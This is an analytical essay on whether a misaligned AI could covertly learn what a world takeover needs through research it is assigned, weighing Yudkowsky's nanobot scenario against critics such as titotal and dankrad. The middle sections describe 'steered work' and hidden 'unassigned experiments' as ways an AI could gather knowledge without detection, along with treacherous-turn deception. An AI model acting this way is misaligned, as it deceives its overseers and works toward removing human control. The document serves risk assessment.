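# Covert experimentation by a misaligned AI through its assigned work

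## The dispute over experiments and the idea of learning through assigned work

Covert experimentation through assigned work is a hypothetical way for an artificial intelligence (AI) system with harmful aims to learn what it needs to take control of the world. People would give the system research, programming or engineering work, as they already do with current systems on a large scale. The system would do the work well while picking up knowledge that serves its own aims.

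The idea of learning through assigned work falls between two positions in an older argument. Some writers hold that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out everything it needs from existing data. Their critics answer that it would have to run experiments, which would take years and attract attention. Even if the critics are right that the AI needs experiments, that need might not protect anyone if people run the experiments for it because they want the results themselves.

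### Misaligned AI, takeover and the treacherous turn

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, describes two ways in which training can produce one. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Or a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both cases show that a competent system can end up with an aim nobody chose, though neither involved a plot. They do not show how often such an aim would make it worthwhile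 for a system to take over the world.

Takeover means that an AI or a group of AIs permanently removes humanity's ability to control events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broader term "loss of control" and names three conditions for it: the AI has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against human control, and people deploy it where it has or can gain the access to do harm. Learning on the job links the first condition to the third, since an AI deployed in a laboratory gains access there and may also become more capable. How much it would still have to learn depends on how capable it already is. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, points out that classic analyses assume AIs strong enough to take over very easily and by many paths. An AI that strong has little left to learn, but a weaker one would have to weigh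 what it does not know against the risk of getting caught while finding out.

The treacherous turn is the point at which a misaligned AI that has behaved well while weak starts to act against humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines researchers who test an AI in a closed environment, see its behaviour improve as its intelligence grows, and release it because of those results. A friendly AI would pass such tests, but so would a hostile one that expected to lose an open conflict. Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept its own shutdown, malfunctioning in a reassuring way to increase the engineers' trust in a successor with similar goals. Or it might have no hostile plan until it discovers an unintended way of satisfying the goal people gave it. In the simplest version, the AI cooperates to build strength, and part of that strength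 could be knowledge.

### The lower-bound scenario and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the best-known scenario in which an AI runs no experiments. He calls it a "lower-bound model" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. The AI, which has internet access, designs molecular machines from existing knowledge, has commercial suppliers make the parts, and finds an unwitting person to do the small amount of manual work that remains. The first machines build better ones, which multiply, spread unnoticed and kill all humans at once. Yudkowsky calls them "diamondoid bacteria". In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal suspects that Yudkowsky invented the term.

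Yudkowsky offers the scenario as a lower bound, reasoning that a mind far more capable than his would find something at least as effective. An objection specific to molecular machines therefore does not refute his argument. An objection to how the AI gets its knowledge is more serious, because it would also apply to other unfamiliar technologies.

That second objection came within about a week. Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, split the plan into its engineering steps and found an "unstated assumption" that the AI would get each one right without the trial and error that human inventors need. He compared the job to building the first aeroplane. The Wright brothers lacked the decades of other people's results that engineers drew on to design a fighter quickly in the 1940s.

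The following year, the pseudonymous writer dankrad (2023) made the point more exactly in *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, arguing that an AI may need far less data than people do, but "it cannot do so from no data". An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because earlier study of each chip in isolation has made its behaviour extremely predictable within its specified range. Molecular machinery has no comparable set of tested parts, so somebody would have to make the parts and measure them.

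Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same style of thinking would, in 2008, have ruled out solving protein folding (predicting a protein's shape), which the AI system AlphaFold 2 later did. The reply is a fair warning against confident claims of impossibility. It is weaker evidence that an AI could skip measurement, since AlphaFold 2, by Yudkowsky's own description, worked from patterns in an existing database of proteins.

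### Three different claims about experiments

"Takeover needs no experiments" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them often passes for an argument for another.

Taken literally, the claim means that takeover needs no experiments at all. An experiment is an action taken on the world, or a choice of what to observe, in order to learn from the result. Ordering a laboratory test and deciding which sensor to watch both count. If a plan requires even one test, the claim is false for that plan. Sokolsky and dankrad direct most of their criticism at this claim, and they have the stronger argument for machines unlike anything that exists.

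A weaker claim is that takeover needs no experiments that people would recognise as dangerous. The AI may run hundreds of tests openly and with funding, and they would pass for ordinary research because they would also be ordinary research. This claim depends on how far useful research overlaps with what the AI needs to know, and on how well overseers can tell the difference. The history of aviation has no bearing on it. dankrad considers an AI that hides its experiments inside work that seems aligned, and grants that this could matter in the long run, but argues that on shorter timescales most of what the AI has to learn is specific to nanomachines and unrelated experiments would not teach it. A commenter under Sokolsky's post wrote that a need for secrecy might severely constrain an AI's trial and error, while human cooperation should let it work much faster than human researchers do.

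The remaining claim concerns speed: takeover needs no experiments that take long enough for people to respond. Here people may notice the tests and even understand them, but too late. Yudkowsky relies on this in *AGI Ruin* when he denies that events will by default unfold slowly enough for people to react. It is also the main thrust of *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The supplement's suggestions include

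- thinking harder until a faster test of equal reliability turns up;
- running many quick, less reliable tests side by side;
- combining several tests into one and untangling the messy result by thought;
- building devices that run the tests faster.

All of these are ways of testing, so none of them supports the literal claim.

The claim about speed depends partly on the turnaround time, *t*, from choosing a test to having its result. Suppose that when people notice something wrong, the plan still needs *n* rounds of testing, each of which depends on the previous result. The AI then needs at least *n* × *t* to finish, and it stays ahead only if that is shorter than the time people take to stop it. Ten rounds would take at least twenty weeks if the turnaround time were two weeks, but could take as little as ten hours if it were an hour.

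Parallel tests shorten the total time only if they reduce the number of rounds that depend on earlier results. The LessWrong essay *Parallelization constraints* gives the example of a robot factory trying to raise its output. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would change that by letting engineers test many changes at once.

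The literal claim, that an AI would not need to experiment, implies the second, that people would not see it coming, and the third, that they would not have time to act. The second and third are independent of each other. A research programme that looks innocent and lasts thirty years fits the second but not the third, while a crash programme that everyone can see fits only the third. A critic who has proved that an AI must experiment has refuted only the literal claim, and has not yet proved that people would see it coming or have time to act.

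### Three ways of learning on the job

Assigned work is relevant mostly to the second claim. An AI can learn from such work in three ways, which one harmless task can illustrate. Suppose a tile factory asks an AI to reduce the number of tiles that crack in the kiln.

Incidental learning is what an AI learns from doing an assigned task exactly as asked. The AI proposes several heating schedules, the engineers run them, and it learns how quickly this clay can heat without cracking. It also learns that one thermometer reads high and that the clay varies from batch to batch. An AI whose aims its developers would fully endorse learns the same things from the same firings.

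Steered work is assigned work in which the AI chooses among acceptable options partly to learn something that serves its own ends. Suppose two sets of trials would serve a tile factory equally well, one varying the heating rate and the other the moisture of the clay. The AI picks moisture because it wants to learn how wet clay behaves, for flowerpots that nobody asked it to design. The factory still gets sound tiles on time and at the same cost.

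An unassigned experiment is a test that the AI runs during a task but that the task does not call for. For example, an AI assigned to study cracks in pottery might add a firing with a different glaze to see what colour comes out, even though colour has nothing to do with cracks.

The extra firing uses glaze and kiln time that the cracking problem doesn't explain. The choice of moisture leaves records that an innocent choice could also have left, and incidental learning involves no misconduct to record. The methods that give the AI more freedom also expose it more. Unassigned experiments can address any question the equipment allows, while steered work is limited to options the employer would accept, and incidental learning to what the task happens to teach. How much a misaligned AI can learn while staying hidden therefore depends on how closely its assigned work relates to what it needs to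 know, and work in a tile factory presumably has little to do with that.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Elements of this possibility appear in a LessWrong discussion. Katja Grace's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014) asked readers for concrete ways an AI on an internet-connected computer could come to control substantial physical resources, because MIRI wanted a better list of them. Many readers proposed something quick, such as hacking or blackmail. One commenter objected that an AI has no reason to hurry as humans do. It might wait fifty years for the technology it wanted, or help scientists and engineers around the world develop it, acting friendly until it no longer needed them. Another pointed out that an AI that expected people to destroy it if they discovered it would prefer a slow, careful rise to a risky early strike.

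These were a few paragraphs of speculation on a forum, with no estimate of how likely any of it was. In the fifty-year version, though, if people want the technology too, they pay for the trials, build the instruments and publish the failures. The AI then needs no secret laboratory and can leave most of the work to them. Sokolsky criticized Yudkowsky but described a similar scenario, in which an AI persuades people to let it run complex experiments for their own supposed benefit, though he expected this to take decades. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has since complained, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, that writing on AI risk dwells on rapid takeover and overlooks the possibility that an AI would wait. His patient AI gathers knowledge as well as resources and influence, but its main protection is that society comes to depend on it.

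The remark closest to the present question came from dankrad in 2023, in the comments on the nanobot post. A reader argued that a superintelligence might need very little data. dankrad maintained the main point but agreed that it was sensible to plan for that case, and suggested that one precaution might be to keep AI out of biotechnology laboratories for now. There it could easily gather a lot of data, which is incidental learning in the terms used above, and perhaps influence experiments to learn what it needed, which is steered work. dankrad also suggested a worldwide warning system around the technologies that a takeover would probably require, so that people would notice specific experiments.

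The remark is slightly at odds with dankrad's earlier answer that unrelated experiments would not help. The two are consistent if the usefulness of the work depends on its relevance to the AI's plan. An AI with a biological plan would learn little of use from running a warehouse, but perhaps a good deal from running a biology laboratory. dankrad offered no evidence about how much, and was thinking of one technology. The same post says that an AI could also take control without nanobots, by using people against one another, and that plan would require different knowledge, from different jobs.

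### The questions an assessor has to answer

One sceptic in the 2014 discussion dismissed the whole exercise as a request for scary stories. Proper analysis, in this commenter's view, would begin with a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's requirements and its motives. The complaint still has force. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that almost nobody is estimating how long an advanced AI would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need. Someone who has to judge whether a misaligned AI could learn its way to takeover through assigned work needs answers to six questions, for a stated plan and a stated level of ability:

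1. How much of the plan could the AI reason out from existing data?
2. What would it still have to test, in how many dependent rounds, and with what turnaround time?
3. Would the work that people actually assign teach it any of this, including tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing and is hard to put in writing?
4. Is there retention, meaning that what the AI learns in one task is available to it, its copies or its successors in another?
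5. Would steered work or unassigned experiments show, and early enough for people to act?
6. Which of the three claims about experiments survives the answers?

Taking the questions in this order saves effort. If an AI could work out the whole plan by reasoning alone, it would have no experiments to hide in its work, and the next four questions would not need answers. If assigned work taught the AI nothing that the plan required, how well it remembered that work would not matter to this route.

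## How far reasoning from existing data can replace experiments

An AI that tried to plan from existing data could fail in two ways. A calculation might take too long, even if the AI knew every relevant law of physics, or the plan might depend on a fact missing from the data. Faster algorithms help with slow calculations but cannot supply the missing fact. People on both sides of the dispute sometimes answer an argument about one problem with an example of the other.

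### Working out a strategy from known rules

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) argues against the belief that some skills come only from practice. It describes what people gain from practice as heuristics, or rules of thumb about which actions tend to work in a given environment for a given goal. If practice were essential, a heuristic would have to depend not only on the structure of the environment and the goal, but also on examples of people trying things and seeing what happened. Ruthenis cannot see what the examples would add, because a complete description of the environment's structure already fixes how likely each action is to lead to each result. That description and the goal together determine the heuristic.

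Someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe and rereads the rules will see, without playing a game, that the centre square is a good opening move, because more lines run through it than through any other. Ruthenis thinks people overrate practice because it is usually the easiest way to learn how an environment works, and because deliberate reasoning is too slow for something like a fist fight. Because a superintelligence would have far more capacity for deliberate reasoning, Ruthenis expects that it could enter an unfamiliar field such as nanotechnology and succeed at the first attempt.

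The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the premise that the environment's structure is already known. One reader objected that this structure is exactly what people need experience to learn. Ruthenis conceded that the essay should have dealt with environments whose structure is hidden, but added that a designer can learn about such an environment indirectly. For example, engineers can build a rocket that works the first time without blowing up full-size prototypes, because small-scale tests and tests without rockets reveal the same physical laws.

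Ruthenis concedes that an AI would need some experiments, but argues that it could choose ones that look nothing like the thing it wants to build. For anyone worried about covert learning, this is hardly more comforting than the claim that an AI needs no experiments at all.

Complete knowledge of the rules may also be less useful than tic-tac-toe suggests. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a computer can go through them all in moments. The rules of chess are just as explicit, yet nobody has computed perfect play. Similarly, *E* and *G* may determine *h* even if deriving it would take more steps than any computer can perform.

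### Getting more out of each test

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and twelve minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people do, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its former time. This fraction never falls below 1 − *f*, however fast the AI thinks.

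They argue that a clever enough AI would also need less testing, because reasoning can replace some of it. The AI could make tests faster or run them in parallel, and it might also notice that earlier observations already contain the answer. Or it might take its ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that functions whichever of them is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as their main example of learning from old observations. General relativity wasn't tested on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, years after he proposed it, but it already accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. They argue that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory for that reason alone. Scientists discount success with old data because people fool themselves and sometimes cheat, and a better reasoner need not share those faults.

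Einstein's general relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers first had to measure the orbit very precisely. Urbain Le Verrier had earlier used the same measurements to predict an unseen planet closer to the Sun, which does not exist. A brilliant person reasoning from good data can therefore reach either a right or a wrong explanation. A superintelligence might have preferred Einstein's theory without making new observations, since the theory had less room for adjustment, but it would still have relied on observations made by others.

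Because tests are expensive, space probe designers cannot release a half-working version and fix whatever breaks, as software engineers do. Instead, they take great care beforehand and equip the probe with general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from Earth. Their care supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but they include the instruments because they expect to need observations they cannot yet foresee, which supports the critics.

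The supplement's example of a device that works whether or not a theory is right is GPS, whose satellites carried one clock setting based on Einstein's theory and one without it. Someone, or something on board, still has to find out which setting keeps the right time, so the experiment takes place inside the device. That would be a real advantage for an AI, because it would not have to arrange a separate test and wait for the result, but it would still be learning from the outcome.

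### Calculations that take too long

titotal, who works in computational physics, starts from the observation that an AI with internet access can simply look up the laws of physics. Using them is harder. The example is the band gap, a range of energies that no electron in a material can have. It determines the colour of an LED and is fundamental to how transistors work, so physicists would very much like to calculate it for any material they choose.

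An exact calculation has to treat all the electrons together. If a physicist divides space into *K* points along each of its three dimensions, *N* electrons have *K*³ᴺ possible arrangements, and the calculation needs a number for each. The smallest repeating unit of table salt that titotal considers has 28 electrons. With only ten points per dimension, just storing the numbers would mean storing 10⁸⁴ of them, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

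Physicists instead use approximations such as the local density approximation (LDA), which treats the electrons roughly as if they were spread evenly. Its running time grows as *N*³, where *N* is the number of electrons. The running time of GW, a more accurate method, grows as *N*⁴. titotal imagines a supercomputer with 128 processor cores that takes one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons and 100 minutes for a GW calculation of the same size. Each tenfold increase in electrons multiplies the LDA time by a thousand and the GW time by ten thousand.

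| Electrons | LDA, growing as *N*³ | GW, growing as *N*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Waiting for a calculation to finish does not guarantee an accurate answer either. LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. Even the best GW results that titotal cites are off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal had asked how long it would take to guarantee an error below 1%, but no available method could guarantee that.

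A cleverer AI might find a faster method. If it found one as accurate as GW whose computing time grew only as *N*³, the largest calculation in the table would take 190 years instead of 19,000. A thousand times more computing power would cut that to about ten weeks, which is feasible. titotal accepts that nobody knows where the limits lie, but replies that no law of nature guarantees a practical method for every problem. That is fair, and the table is a useful warning about how fast computing time can grow, though it doesn't prove that an AI could never do better.

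Some of the improvement has already happened. LDA is a form of density functional theory, which groups the electron interactions that are hardest to calculate into a single term whose exact form is unknown. Microsoft Research's Skala, released in 2025, is a neural network that learned this term from very accurate, computationally demanding calculations on small molecules. It predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms with an error of about one kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy chemists usually aim for, and takes roughly as much computing time as much cruder methods. The reference data also came from calculations, so the method improved without new laboratory work.

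It is harder to know whether such a model still holds for a structure far larger or stranger than anything in its training data. A commenter on dankrad's post about nanobots listed ways to check an approximation without a new experiment: compare it with a simulation that uses more computation, prove a bound on its error, or test it against measurements already online, such as how water heats up. The commenter added that once an engineer understands the basic components, the larger design needs much less detail, just as a circuit designer can ignore how charge moves inside each transistor. These methods work best for systems similar to ones people have already measured. For a molecular machine unlike anything in the literature, there would be few published measurements to check against, and the more demanding simulation might take too much computation to run even once.

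### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

A sceptic might want an argument that no algorithm could ever solve certain problems quickly, which would be a firmer basis than the present state of the art. Such arguments usually rest on unproved conjectures, and an important conjecture of this kind turned out to be false in October 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once, where each condition involves three of *n* true-or-false variables. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which Cook briefly sets out in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), was that the worst cases need exponential time. A better algorithm might replace the 2 with a smaller number, but each added variable would still multiply the work by some fixed factor.

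The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal research version of the company's AI, Claude, found the core of the algorithm without human input, and the result has a formal proof that a computer can check.

Earlier results that assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) have lost their support, so sceptics can no longer cite them as evidence that a design problem must take exponential time. But in practice the AI gains almost nothing. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless a problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. A later algorithm may lower the threshold, but a subexponential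 algorithm can still be too slow to use. One that took 2 to the power √*n* steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that whether P equals NP also remains open, and that the refutation does not supply a general shortcut for hard problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. If P equalled NP, a computer could find a solution in polynomial time whenever it could check one in polynomial time. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, and titotal assumes so too when discussing problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities. The band-gap table does not depend on whether P equals NP, because both of its methods already run in polynomial time, and a calculation that takes 19,000 years is still too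 slow.

How the refutation came about probably matters more here than the theorem. By reasoning alone, an AI overturned an assumption that experts had built on for decades, so nobody should be very confident in a limit on AI that is inferred from people's failure to find a way round it. But this was mathematics, where a computer can check the finished argument. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), researchers in mathematics can often judge an idea without touching the physical world, while in biology "progress runs through the lab".

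### Facts that thought cannot supply

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay, drawing on an analysis by the research group AI Impacts, argued that no intelligence could play an unfamiliar pinball table expertly after seeing only a photograph. The photograph does not show how worn the bumpers are or where the surface is slightly uneven. Every bounce also magnifies small errors in the ball's predicted position. If each bounce multiplied the error by five, an uncertainty of a thousandth of a millimetre would grow to about two metres after nine bounces, which is longer than the table. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about four bounces.

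The commenter thought an AI would not need the thousands of games that a human player does, because a camera and some well-chosen shots could reveal most of the table's peculiarities. Ruthenis replied that this was the essay's point, since sensors had replaced practice. But someone still has to set up the camera and roll the ball, so this approach reduces the number of experiments without eliminating them.

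Ruthenis also argued that nanotechnology is easier than pinball in one respect. Each pinball table has its own dents, whereas the laws of physics are the same everywhere and leave traces in all existing data. Like Yudkowsky, Ruthenis cites AlphaFold as a sign that an AI could get far more out of existing data than people have. For molecular machines, this depends on whether the data narrow the possibilities to one design that works. Ruthenis calls this a matter of informal judgement, and nobody has shown it either way.

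titotal's example of a missing fact is a password. An AI chats with an employee for a week and then has one chance to guess the password, of up to ten characters, that blocks its access to the internet. Ten lower-case letters alone allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ combinations. The AI can do much better than chance, because people like words and names, and the conversation tells it something about this particular person. Now suppose it finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. A stranger chose that name twenty years ago, before the employee's parents adopted the animal, and nothing in the conversation bears on it. If one cat in fifty has the most popular name, the AI has a one-in-fifty chance of guessing right. After a million years of thought it still has a one-in-fifty chance.

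dankrad's claim that somebody must measure new molecular parts is of the same kind, and dankrad compares it to particle physics. Physicists needed accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies, because measurements made for other purposes said nothing about it. Even ten thousand parallel attempts at a molecular machine would not be enough, dankrad argues, if the AI could not learn from the results and try again. AlphaFold does not impress dankrad as a counterexample, since proteins consist of a small set of building blocks that behave quite predictably, and knowing a protein's shape is a long way from knowing what it does.

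The two sides differ mainly where the analogy with the cat's name fails. A cat's name is arbitrary, but a molecule's properties follow from known physical laws. In principle they can be calculated, so dankrad's claim that the data do not exist depends partly on the calculation being too hard. The claim would be weaker if methods like Skala extended to large and unfamiliar structures. No such method could weaken it for facts that are arbitrary from the AI's point of view, such as the impurities in one batch of silicon or the wear on one machine.

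*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a broader version of the missing-facts argument, disputing that AI systems confined to a data centre could improve themselves into superintelligence. Reed argues that for most jobs, AI companies have plenty of text about the work but no record of anyone doing it, so learning more from each example would not help. Simulation is a poor substitute because the AI cannot tell whether success in the simulation means success outside it. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Some data, such as what customers will pay for, also do not exist until somebody offers the product.

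Reed concludes that AIs will have to work in the economy to become capable at most things, and regards this as good news because learning that way would be slow and expensive. For covert learning it is mixed news at best, because if deployment is the only source of the missing data, a misaligned AI would get the data by doing what its employers asked.

### Designing around what is hard to predict

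An engineer only has to predict what determines whether a design works. Another commenter on dankrad's post made this case with passages from *Radical Abundance*, a book by Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular manufacturing. Nobody can calculate how turbulent water will swirl inside a pipe, but the tap still runs because the pipe confines the swirling, so the details do not matter. Engineers also lack a perfect theory of metal fatigue, so they make aircraft wings stronger than their calculations require, and the wings rarely break.

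Yudkowsky had applied the same idea to proteins. Under dankrad's post, he recalled arguing in 2008 only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of proteins it had chosen for being especially predictable. This is a good answer to arguments from computational hardness, which mostly concern the worst cases, because an AI that chooses its own design can avoid those cases.

This argument is a weaker answer to dankrad, who agreed that engineers work this way but pointed out that finding a reliable design first takes a lot of experimentation. Transistors are reliable now because people made and measured many unreliable ones. Drexler's own passages support dankrad's point. Drexler writes that no one calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel; engineers look it up in a table, or clamp a sample in a machine and pull until it breaks. A safety margin is useful only to someone who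 knows roughly how wrong the estimate could be, and for an unfamiliar material that knowledge comes from testing samples.

The commenter also argued that people depend on experiments because they reason badly, and that a mind that made few mistakes could combine thousands of faint clues into strong evidence. Astronomers worked out what the Sun is made of by analysing sunlight, though somebody in the 1500s might have said this could never be known without going there to take samples. To read the light, astronomers needed to know which colours each element gives off, which chemists had learned by heating the elements in laboratories. The discovery therefore still required experiments, though much easier ones than a journey to the Sun.

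Even this commenter, dankrad's main opponent, was not very confident that a superintelligence could design working nanobots without first running any experiments. Asked to bet on it at even odds, the commenter would have preferred not to bet, and would have chosen "yes" only if forced. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than the length of their exchange suggests, since dankrad thinks the feat impossible and the commenter puts the odds close to even.

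### What protein design shows about getting it right the first time

Laboratory tests have now measured how often designs based on existing knowledge work for one kind of molecule, the binder. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, and finding one is often an early step towards a drug. An AI can design a binder on a computer, and a laboratory then makes it and measures whether it attaches to the target.

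OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports evidence of binding for all five targets. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. A partner company made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this result with the 19% originally reported for RFdiffusion, a specialised design program.

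A success rate of 10.9% gives an estimate of how many designs an AI would have to test. If each design has an independent chance *p* of binding, the chance that at least one of *n* designs binds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.109, a single untested design would probably fail, but a batch of 26 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one that binds.

The assumption of independence is too optimistic. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 hits for the five targets. If the laboratory tested about 64 designs for each target, the same formula gives nine designs for the easiest target and about 190 for the hardest. The average of 26 is therefore far too low for anyone who needs the hardest target.

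*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a larger trial at Anthropic that shows the same problem more clearly. Two Claude models researched their targets, ran publicly available design programs and submitted ranked lists, with no human input into the designs. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. On one target 72 of 90 designs bound, and on another none of 90 did. Ninety failures are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 3%, so it is unclear whether another hundred attempts would have produced a binder. The computer scores did not adequately predict which targets would be difficult. Typical scores were 0.68 to 0.70 for the three least successful targets and 0.72 for two of the targets where Claude did well. Another target clumped together under the test conditions, and 120 designs for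 it produced no usable measurement.

The trial also comes close to testing the one-shot claim directly. If the laboratories had made only the design that Claude ranked first, they would have found a binder for 20 of 41 lists. That is remarkable for a task that used to mean screening 10,000 to 100,000 candidates, but a long plan needs far higher reliability because errors compound, as another commenter on dankrad's post pointed out. Five independent steps that each worked half the time would all succeed about 3% of the time.

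Much of Claude's success also came from other people's experiments. Researchers had chosen its scoring method by checking it against 3,532 earlier designs, 391 of which had bound in the laboratory. Its instructions ran to about 16,000 words, a third of them scientific guidance, and its reading list included the results of past design competitions. Reasoning could replace thousands of new tests because the results of thousands of earlier ones, including the failures, were available. OpenAI's second set of experiments also relied on earlier work, since the model redesigned parts of antibodies and similar proteins that already worked. 凤凰网 reports that 70% of the new sequences in one group bound and 66% in another, compared with 11% when the model designed binders from scratch. One would expect such a gap from dankrad's point about circuit boards built from familiar chips.

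NVIDIA's specialised design program, *Proteina-Complexa*, achieved even higher hit rates for some targets, up to 63.5%, in a campaign that screened more than a million candidates against 133 targets. Success rates will probably keep rising, so the estimate of 26 designs may soon be pessimistic for an ordinary target. But it is easier to design a protein that binds than one that does a job inside a living body, and oaoage notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. When OpenAI described an earlier protein model, it called purely computational evaluations "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean greater usefulness in the real world.

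An assessor therefore needs to know whether a plan resembles binder design. Where people have studied the parts for decades and published their failures, an AI may need a few dozen tests instead of tens of thousands, and it can order those few dozen together in one round. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the laboratory stage still takes weeks, whatever the software. If the whole batch fails, as it did for one of Claude's targets, the AI has to wait weeks more for another round, and it may not know what to change.

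## Listing what a takeover plan must learn and how much testing it needs

Unlike designing a protein binder, which is one task, carrying out a takeover plan would combine many kinds of tasks. An assessor can estimate how much testing a plan needs by listing everything the AI would have to know for the plan to work, then asking how the AI could learn each item. The AI might read what people have written, simulate something from known rules, observe, or intervene by changing something to see what happens. Choosing what to observe counts as an experiment here, so only reading and simulation involve no experiments.

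### Sorting the unknowns

The tile factory gives an example of each kind of unknown.

| What the plan depends on | Example in a tile factory | What usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| General laws | How clay changes as it dries and heats | Reading |
| Properties of a particular system | Which corner of this kiln runs hot | Simulation for a first estimate, then measurement |
| Private or changing facts | What a rival will charge next month | Observation, close to the time |
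| Tacit knowledge | How a good glazer moves the spray gun | Practice, or hiring someone who has practised |
| Reactions of people and institutions | Whether customers will pay more | Observation of similar cases, then trying it |

General laws need the least testing of anything on the list, but they are rarely enough to answer a question about a particular object. titotal gives the example of finding the band gap of a block of silicon. Even an exact solution of the equations would not give the answer, because the band gap also depends on the block's impurities, temperature and pressure, which somebody has to measure.

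Simulation can still reduce the number of measurements needed. Physicists looking for a material with a certain property may start with thousands of candidates, so they discard most of them with a rough simulation, run a better one on the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory. The simulations can be somewhat inaccurate, as long as they don't rule out the good candidates.

Private facts go out of date. An AI that learned a laboratory's staff rota in spring can't rely on it in autumn, so continuing access is more useful than a large archive for learning facts of this kind.

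People's reactions are hard to predict for a similar reason. titotal imagines an AI trying to learn about someone from one irritated message. The sender may be a grumpy person, or their boss may have shouted at them that morning, or a car alarm may have kept them awake. To tell which, the AI would need to know about the person's day as well as their character. Large institutions may be easier to predict because they have written procedures and a record of past decisions. But no government has a record of responding to an attempted AI takeover, and an AI that studied past coups and epidemics would have to guess how closely they resembled one.

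### The five steps of the lower-bound scenario

titotal went through Yudkowsky's lower-bound scenario in this way, dividing it into five steps. A step counted as computable if the AI could carry it out within the first few tries and with almost no experiments. titotal calls all five answers guesses and impressions, and claims no expertise in bioweapons.

Two of the steps seemed feasible to titotal. The first was deceiving the laboratories, which titotal guessed would be easy because the AI only has to pass for a human in brief exchanges, though it could never rule out a suspicious researcher or a monitoring system. The second was getting the first microscopic factory to build a better one. This could not go perfectly, but mistakes at that stage would do little harm, so titotal was willing to assume the AI could do it if the plan was possible at all.

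titotal doubted the other three. Designing proteins that assemble into the first factory was unlikely to work, because the AI would have to predict how the proteins respond to outside forces as well as what shape they take. Making a weapon that works on everybody was probably not computable, since human bodies and their surroundings vary too much. Nor, probably, was coordinating its use across the planet, though titotal had looked into that step less. It would also have to succeed almost immediately, because people notice when large numbers of them die.

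titotal then put the chance that at least one step is not computable within practical limits at more than 99%. To see what this requires, suppose the AI had a 95% chance of deceiving the laboratories and a 90% chance of getting the second factory built. If the steps are independent, the three doubtful ones would need chances of about 22% each, since 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.22³ is about 0.009. That is a reasonable reading of "unlikely" and "probably not".

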